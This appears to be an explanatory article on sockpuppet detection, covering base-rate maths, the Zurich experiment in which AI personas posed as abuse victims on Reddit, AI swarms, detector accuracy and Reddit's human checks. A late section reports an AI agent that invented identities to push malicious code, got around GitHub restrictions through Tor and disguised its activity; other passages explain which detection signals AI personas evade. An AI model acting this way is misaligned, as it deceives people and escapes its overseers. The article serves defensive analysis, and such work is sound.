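### Why most alarms can be false

As with CoordGuard's alarms, most of a detector's flags can be wrong when sockpuppets are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of sockpuppets and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts. On a site with 100,000 accounts, 500 of them sockpuppets, it would flag 450 sockpuppets and 995 ordinary accounts. Only about 31% of its 1,445 flags would be correct.

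A rate of one in 200 is realistic for some sites. Kumar and colleagues' rule labelled one account in 188 as a sockpuppet at the A.V. Club, but one in 1,182 at the political news site The Hill. The true rates could be higher because the rule was cautious.

| Sockpuppets among the accounts checked | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,182 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 31% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

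Wikipedia's practice of checking only accounts that someone has reason to suspect therefore makes sense. The last row may be too optimistic, though, because honest people under suspicion often resemble sockpuppets, so the program would probably flag more than 1% of them.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers usually test on collections with many sockpuppets. In Raszewski and De Kock's test, sockpuppets wrote about a third of the messages, and the results imply that the program wrongly flagged roughly one innocent message in six. At that rate, if the operator wrote only one message in 200, about 2% of the program's flags would be correct.

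Combining signals helps if they are independent. A flag from the program in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90. Two independent flags of this strength have a combined ratio of 8,100, which would raise the chance that an account is a sockpuppet from one in 200 to about 98%. But two detectors can make the same mistake. A check of IP addresses and a check of timing would both flag the couple who comment on baseball from home, and the second flag would add little.

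## AI-run personas and the detection signals they weaken

Running sockpuppets by hand is slow, because the operator has to write for every account, remember what each has claimed and give each a distinct writing style. A language model can do most of this work cheaply. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write as invented people on Reddit, without telling the users they argued with.

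### The Zurich experiment

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta", which gave the researchers a public measure of persuasion. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

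- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalized:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, as guessed by another model from the poster's history.
- **Community aligned:** a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

The software produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model picked the best. The researchers say they also read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

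In many of the comments, the AI claimed a false identity. The identities listed in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), a copy of the moderators' later announcement, include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found first-person claims to an identity in 43% of the 1,532 comments they analyzed.

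| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users' direct replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Guessing who the poster was made no clear difference, since the first two results are almost the same. The comparison with ordinary users is probably too favourable to the models. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted. It is unclear from the draft whether they did the same for ordinary users. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, leaving out deleted posts would have raised the models' rates. The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%, which is still nearly three times the ordinary rate.

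### Objections and the university's response

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025 and gave them a list of the accounts. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told their users on 26 April. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the community bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had profiled posters and impersonated victims of abuse. They also said that the university's ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

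404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the instructions for the profiling model falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell research lab on online communities, was more concerned about the community as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether the community can still serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people.

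The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the study would have been impossible if users had known about it. They also said the ethics committee had approved their approach. However, the university said its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

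The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand. It initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. After public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, so the persuasion figures come from an unreviewed draft.

### What Reddit and its users noticed

Reddit's systems caught more of the experiment's AI-run accounts than the headlines suggested. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The other 13 stayed active until the researchers disclosed them. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about the experiment, so it apparently banned the 21 accounts without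 realizing they were part of one. Nobody has explained which signals led to the bans.

The surviving accounts each posted only about once a day, in a community that receives about 7,000 posts a day. Ho's article gives an average of 10 to 15 posts a day, but this must be the total for all the accounts, because 1,783 comments in four months is about 15 a day.

The draft's claim that users never raised concerns about AI is weaker evidence than it seems. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to assure users that discussing the fake accounts there would not break the community's Rule 3, which suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations. Suspicious users could have written privately to the moderators instead, and the researchers would not have seen those messages.

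The experiment also did not test planted agreement. The 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never appeared together. They weren't designed to support one another or promote anything. Thirteen accounts that all recommended the same file-conversion tool would have left shared links and threads for investigators to find, and the Zurich experiment did not measure how long such a group would last.

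Even these accounts left patterns. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and the software was designed to post each one about 15 minutes after the original post, with some random variation. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of comments cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and that 93% contained disagreement. They call the comments' style a signature of the AI accounts because earlier studies of the same community found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority. The disagreement is weaker evidence of AI use, since the community's rules require direct replies to challenge the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same threads or test whether the style could identify an account.

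### The warning about AI swarms

The Zurich team had to check every comment by hand. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about AI accounts that would hardly need people. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas and make a minority view look like a broad consensus.

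Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms would escape many existing detectors, which look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Three common signals would weaken:

- **Shared wording:** a model can make the same point differently for each account.
- **Thin history:** a model can keep an account chatting about unrelated subjects for months. The Zurich accounts together earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.
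- **Fixed schedules:** software can vary when each account posts.

There is good evidence that wording has become an unreliable way to detect fake accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studied Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and concluded that one person controlled four accounts that had written 131,399 of its 405,707 comments (32%). The average similarity between comments by the same account was 0.157 for these four, compared with 0.258 for a typical account, so a search for repetitive text would have ranked them as less suspicious than average. They were still easy to find because they posted so much, which a careful operator would avoid.

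Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that much of their article is a forecast. They also describe Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That result should temper expectations about the effect of fake accounts, but Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on human-run campaigns, such as their cost and slow pace.

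An operator who wants to influence AI systems may not need sophisticated AI-run personas. Schroeder and colleagues also discuss the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer from this that the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If they are right, the operators judged that crude duplication was good enough for that purpose.

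### How well detectors work on AI accounts

Simulations support the concern about older detectors. *TeleTwin* describes an experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on traditional bot datasets became less accurate when tested on accounts run by language models. It also notes that tools for recognizing AI-written text classify one message at a time and have limited reliability on short posts. Even a perfect tool of this kind would not reveal coordination, because many honest people now write with AI.

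People may have trouble with whole conversations too. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people judge Reddit discussions in which a model had written every participant's comments. Their accuracy improved with length up to eight comments and then declined. Many noticed that the AI discussions were too polite and formal. But the researchers had given the models only a minimal prompt with no personas, so an operator who put in more effort could probably remove much of that politeness and formality.

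Asking a language model to spot fake accounts is not an easy solution. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested open models as detectors on three older collections of social media accounts.

| Collection | Bots found | Flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twibot-20 | 61.5% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Cresci-2017 | 46.4% | 58.2% | 80.7% |
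| Caverlee-2011 | 59.0% | 74.4% | 69.3% |

The figures for Twibot-20 imply that about 54% of its accounts were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been right 54% of the time. They also imply that the model flagged about 27% of the genuine accounts. At that rate, if only one account in 200 were a bot, about 99% of the model's flags would be wrong. A conventional detector called BotBuster did better on all three collections.

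These models were small and well behind current ones, and the collections predate AI-written personas. A stronger model might recognize old bots more reliably, but the accounts it had to find would also have improved. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that published scores are often too high in any case, because researchers compare bots with randomly chosen users, who are easy to tell apart from them. It recommends comparing bots with honest people who post as often, and testing detectors on later events and other platforms.

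AI personas may also create new detection signals. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested eight personas on 180 topics from r/changemyview, found that they stayed in character more consistently than seems natural, and suggests measuring an account's consistency over time. However, the test used only short, single replies, and an operator who knew about such a detector could tell the model to contradict itself occasionally.

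### What an operator still has to share

However varied the personas are, they have to promote the same products to be useful. Suppose an agency uses 20 AI-written accounts to promote ten obscure products on a site with 100,000 honest accounts. Each agency account recommends five of the products, chosen at random, and each honest account has a 1 in 500 chance of mentioning any given one. About 95 of the 190 pairs of agency accounts will have at least three products in common. Among pairs that include an honest account, only about 0.2 will, on average. Comparing the products that accounts recommend works even if no two posts share a phrase or appear at similar times.

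Real users' tastes are related, so honest accounts would overlap more than in this example. The larger problem is that the agency can stop reusing accounts. If each account promotes only one product, the agency's accounts look much like the roughly 200 honest accounts that mention the same product. The agency then needs 100 accounts instead of 20 to keep ten recommendations per product. If only 13 in 34 survived, as in Zurich, it would have to open about 260 accounts instead of 50.

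AI makes it easier to write posts for fake accounts, but the operator still has to register each account and connect to the internet, so the network addresses and devices that the site's owner can see remain useful for detection. Payments can link a client, an agency and the people who post for it, though investigators rarely see payment records without a court order or a leak.

When an operator uses a commercial model, the AI company may see one customer requesting text for dozens of personas, which forum moderators can't see. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* points out that operators can avoid that exposure by running an open model on their own ordinary computers.

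### An AI agent that invented identities

In July 2026 an AI agent created false identities without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

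In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

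The design resembles the pressure on XZ's maintainer in 2022, but that operation took more than two years, while all the behaviour AISI found happened within four days. The agent had no record of useful work like Jia Tan's, which may have made it easier to turn down, though a later agent with more time might build such a record.

AISI's security team noticed the activity because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The maintainer stopped the code itself. Neither the security team nor the maintainer needed to work out from the writing that the supporters were fake.

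The incident shows that an operator may not need to plan a sockpuppet campaign in detail, because a capable agent can devise one to finish its task. It doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Mistakes in the task also led some agents to believe they could not solve it within the permitted limits, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that the people were real.

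### Proof that a person exists

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced checks to confirm that users are human on 25 March 2026, along with labels for permitted automated accounts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit will use the checks only in "rare" cases, when an account shows signs of automated posting, and may restrict accounts that fail. Unusually fast posting is one such sign, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026).

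Accounts can pass Reddit's check with a passkey (a login stored on a device and unlocked by touch or face scan), another biometric service or, in some countries, a government document. Slashdot quotes Huffman as saying the aim is to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is". Reddit still allows posts written with AI unless a community bans them.

These checks might not have stopped the Zurich accounts, which posted about once a day and may never have looked automated enough to trigger one. If Reddit had checked them, the researchers could have passed by unlocking a passkey themselves. The check shows that a person was present when the account was tested, but a model can write everything the account posts afterwards.

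A person can also verify more than one account unless the system limits each person to one. That limit is hard to enforce without linking accounts to identities, which Reddit wants to avoid. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports Huffman's promise that no system will reveal a user's real-world identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to an outside company. This protects people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including abuse survivors like those the Zurich models pretended to be.

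Even a strict limit of one account per person would not stop paid endorsements. If a company pays ten people to recommend its product, each can honestly comply with the limit, but their posts are not independent.
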